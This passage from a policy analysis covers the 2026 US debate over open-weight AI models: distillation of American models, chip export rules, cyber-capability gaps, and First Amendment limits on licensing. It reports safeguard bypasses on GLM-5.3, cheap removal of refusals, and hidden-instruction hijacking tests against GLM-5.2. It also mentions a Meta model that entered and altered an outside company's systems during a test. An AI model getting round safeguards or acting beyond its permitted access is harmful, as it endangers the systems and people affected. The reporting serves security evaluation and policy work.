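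Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the executive branch had neither put Chinese developers on the Entity List for distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on it. Zhou describes a narrower response of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. Congress passed one such ban in December 2025, in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which required the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems.

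The November report by the two House committees shows how hard a wider ban would be to enforce. The committees began their inquiry in April 2026 and obtained documents or briefings from the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees found that such use was widespread across the economy but often hard to track, because developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

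Garbarino and Moolenaar compared the situation to Huawei, whose cheap equipment American phone carriers kept buying after Congress warned against it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese network equipment. The comparison explains why the chairmen want to act early, though a company can change a model without physically removing equipment. The committees reply that finding every copy of a model is harder than finding a piece of equipment, and that replacing a model can take months.

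The committees' recommendations have five aims: building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use, sharing information about threats, penalizing "illicit extraction", and setting lasting rules with allies. The committees can't put these proposals into effect on their own.

### The distillation allegations

The committees use "illicit extraction" to mean distilling American models without permission. A developer can do this with just accounts at the American company, so even strict security around the weights would not prevent it. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models. The committees also accuse American firms of helping to supply training data.

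They also claim that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on such copying. This claim is less well supported than the allegation of copying itself. Records of fake accounts can show that a developer collected the answers, but it is much harder to work out how good its model would have been without them, because the developer also has its own data, engineers and training methods.

AI companies have begun to defend against distillation. Zhou writes that in October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale distillation attempts and introduced new safeguards. One, called "preserved thinking", stops users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

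The government has been slower to act against distillation itself. In the June order, Trump declared it US policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but none of the order's specific instructions deals with distillation. It directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is a different offence.

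Distillation also complicates the effort to promote American open models. Revell reports that Bessent said Chinese firms were distilling closed American models, and that he called for more American open models in response. But according to the Manhattan Institute, the leading American companies keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. Publishing a model's weights would make distillation even easier, since anyone could generate unlimited answers on their own machines without opening an account.

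### What the government had adopted by December 2026

The broadest measure against Chinese developers was the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. In the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule as closing a loophole that China had exploited for years. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from the US government, which is restricting their computing power, and from American AI companies, which are trying to stop distillation.

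The rule could delay future Chinese models or make them worse, but Americans can keep using the ones they have already downloaded. In early December, Congress was still working on its next annual defence bill, and members were considering adding stricter chip controls. No new measure in the bill on chips or Chinese models had yet become law.

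## Do open-weight models strengthen or weaken US security?

Open-weight models can both strengthen and weaken US security. Nobody can recall a published model, and users can remove its safeguards, as security hawks, mainly members of Congress and some closed-weight developers, point out. But industry is right that banning American open models would do little about this danger, because most of the best open models are now Chinese. The case for testing the most capable open models before release is stronger than the case for a ban, but the government's voluntary scheme reportedly leaves them out.

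### What the hawks fear

The hawks first worried that American weights would reach China. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's open-weight model Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Meta could not take the model back. The hawks also saw open release as a way around the controls on advanced chips. A Chinese laboratory that can't buy enough chips to train a leading model can download one that an American company has already trained.

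ChatBIT is weak evidence of harm because the researchers used a small, old version of Llama, and a research paper about a tool doesn't show that soldiers use it.

In January 2025, days after a new model from DeepSeek alarmed Washington, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to ban Americans from exporting AI technology to China or importing it from there. Such a broad ban would have been hard to reconcile with open publication, since anything on a public website can reach China. The bill did not become law.

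By 2026 the hawks were more worried about Chinese weights, which criminals anywhere can download. Their main example is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai itself warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic then tested those safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), they report that simple techniques got past them 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

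Anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee say this takes a few thousand dollars of computing. Z.ai can't watch for misuse or fix the weakness when the model runs on someone else's computer.

The committees also fear that American businesses will come to depend on Chinese developers. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) had described similar plans in July. A company that was cut off would still have the model it had already downloaded, so it would be hurt less than if it lost access to a closed model that runs on the developer's servers. But it might have to pay for the next version or do without it.

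### Industry's case

On 24 July 2026 more than 250 companies and organisations signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts on its website. They argue that open weights let a business run a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay for a leading model only when it needs one. They also say that customers can keep control of their data, adapt the model and avoid relying on a single supplier, and that competition lowers prices.

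The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They think more outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in an open model, while a closed one may fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They also think it is dangerous to make the country depend on a few closed models.

They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control on release and modified copies are hard to trace. They propose avoiding "premature restrictions", which could drive innovation overseas, and giving start-ups and researchers more computing power. They want the government to deal with unlawful copying of closed models without restricting distillation in general. They don't say when a restriction would stop being premature, or what to do about a model that is too dangerous to publish.

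Events in June 2026 lend some support to the warning about driving innovation overseas. Z.ai quickly advertised GLM-5.2 after the export order on Anthropic's models. A day after GLM-5.2's release, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. But both models must have been nearly finished before the order. The order restricted closed models, so it gave foreign customers a reason to look for alternatives, but it doesn't show what would happen if Washington restricted open ones.

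In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to keep open-weight models available, pointing to lower AI costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out servers. Meta has built much of its AI strategy on open releases. DoorDash, one of the companies the House committees questioned about Chinese models, also signed. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed models and would benefit if the government restricted free competitors, so its warnings about GLM-5.3 also warrant some caution.

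OpenAI signed, but some of its senior people have been much less enthusiastic. On 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In July Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning they discourage investment in the next generation of leading models. If Ball is right, free models could erode the American lead by taking away the revenue that pays for it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* rejects Ball's argument as a misunderstanding of how markets create value, and favours a mix of open and closed models.

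### How far behind are open models?

If open models are well behind closed ones, defenders can use a new closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers can run a similar model without safeguards. Evaluators usually express the gap in months. They test an open model, find an older closed model that performed about as well, and compare their release dates.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested GLM-5.2 that month, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's later estimate for the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers GLM-5.3.

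| Evaluator | Open model | Ability | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | overall | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | overall | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | hacking | about 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6 to 7 |

UK AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months, so open models had been catching up. Epoch AI uses a different index, so Barry's higher figure for GLM-5.3 doesn't show that open models have since fallen further behind.

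Open-weight models that trail closed ones by only a few months can still be much less capable, especially after the big advances in closed models in April 2026. In July, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in V8, a part of the Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

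Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack once in ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself if someone first gave it access. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

GLM-5.3 appeared a month later, and in September CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The House committees go further and treat it as comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April only to selected organisations. Their source for the comparison is an American developer, evidently Anthropic, so their report does not independently confirm it. Barry's estimate gives some reason to doubt the comparison, because six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release was early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

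These estimates cannot show how far ahead developers' unreleased models are. They may also understate what an attacker could do with an open model, because CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its built-in safeguards in place. This probably mattered little for hacking, since the safeguards were easy to avoid. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI gave it without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

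CAISI's results don't support judging all Chinese models insecure. Its testers hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to try to hijack the Chinese model GLM-5.2 while it worked for a user. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded. The model resisted CAISI's tailored attacks better than other open models did, but less well than closed American ones.

### Who uses Chinese open models?

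Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese. The number of people using them is harder to measure. In November 2025, researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, found that Chinese models accounted for about 17 percent of downloads over the previous year and American models for about 16 percent.

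Those figures are a year old, and downloads are a poor measure of use because an automated system may download the same file a thousand times, and a bank may download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers. The House committees looked at business use directly but requested documents and briefings from only three companies, too few to estimate a market share.

Price probably explains much of the demand. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and a comparable closed model cost $15.17, based on developers' advertised prices and tasks that both models solved every time. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with the closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. These results support industry's argument about cost, but the same low prices are available to attackers.

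### Are attackers using them?

The House committees describe how attackers breached several of the largest banks and other financial institutions in South Korea within days in late September and early October. According to public reports the committees cite, the attackers used an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals can do real damage with such a model, but they may not have needed published weights, because DeepSeek also sells access to its models online. One case also can't show how common such attacks are.

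Open weights also help defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, but developers can help defenders without publishing weights. The organisations that got early access to Mythos Preview from Anthropic found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. However, a small hospital or a volunteer software project is unlikely to be on a developer's list of trusted partners, and an open model may be the only capable one it can afford. Z.ai tried a compromise by working with vetted security partners for two weeks before it released GLM-5.3's weights, but that is very little time to find flaws, write fixes and get people to install them.

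### Could the government keep a dangerous model out of use?

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes a general ban on open models but wants the government to test them the same way as closed ones. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got into an outside company's systems during a security test and altered them. Meta planned to publish the weights of that model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the new model from testing for that reason.

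Critics reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can defeat a closed model's safeguards too. However, the developer of a closed model has other ways to stop them. A better answer is for testers to remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can then do. If it can do serious damage, the government and the developer find out while there is still time to keep the weights private. Otherwise, the developer can publish the model with more confidence.

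MacCarthy would eventually make the tests mandatory and ban models that fail. He would enforce the ban through sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He also quotes an objection from the AI reporter Tony Peng: "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." Peng expects a ban to stop legitimate American companies while criminals abroad download the files.

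The size of the best models makes MacCarthy's plan more plausible. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, which fill 320 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. That is far more than an ordinary computer has, so most people would have to rent a server or pay a host to run the model. The US can enforce a ban against the big hosts. But a criminal gang needs only one server in a country that won't cooperate, or an account under a false name, and compressing the weights reduces the hardware it needs. The ban would therefore work better against ordinary businesses and casual misuse than against the organised criminals and foreign states that most worry the hawks.

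MacCarthy accepts that foreign servers are the main difficulty and hopes for an agreement with China. He would make passing American tests a condition of access to the American market. A Chinese developer that sells services to large American customers might comply, but one that gives its model away has less to lose from being shut out.

In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) writes that export controls on software and data have historically worked much less well than controls on physical goods. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks from open models if officials choose the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because few companies make the most advanced ones and nobody can copy them like a file. BIS's November 2026 rule targets chips, though it came too late to affect GLM-5.3.

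Hedlin would instead make building safer American open models a national priority. Developers could, for example, leave dangerous biological material out of the training data, so that removing the safeguards reveals less. This is harder for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

### Would a licence to publish survive in court?

A law that required American developers to get permission before publishing weights would also face a First Amendment challenge. US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking until an official approves. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, share an encryption program and a paper about it. A federal court ruled that both the paper and the program's source code were speech, as an essay in Lawfare recounts. An appeals panel agreed in 1999,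 but the appeals court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. The government then loosened its encryption rules, and the case never produced a final answer.

Weights seem to have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. Programmers write source code and can read one another's ideas in it, but nobody can read ideas in the billions of numbers that a computer produces in training. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing, so the government may restrict them because of the dangerous things they make possible. Another Lawfare essay accepts that the government can regulate AI but warns that courts may strike down laws that don't carefully define which part of an AI system they cover.

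Vagle wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections, and earlier rulings suggest what these might look like. In cases about official permission to speak, courts have looked for clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt judicial review. An order against publication as vague as the June 2026 letter to Anthropic would therefore be much harder to defend than a rule with a published threshold.

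Restricting Chinese weights could raise a constitutional problem too. Foreign developers abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, but Americans have some right to receive what foreigners publish. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A court that treated weights as speech might apply the same principle to an American who wanted to download a Chinese model.
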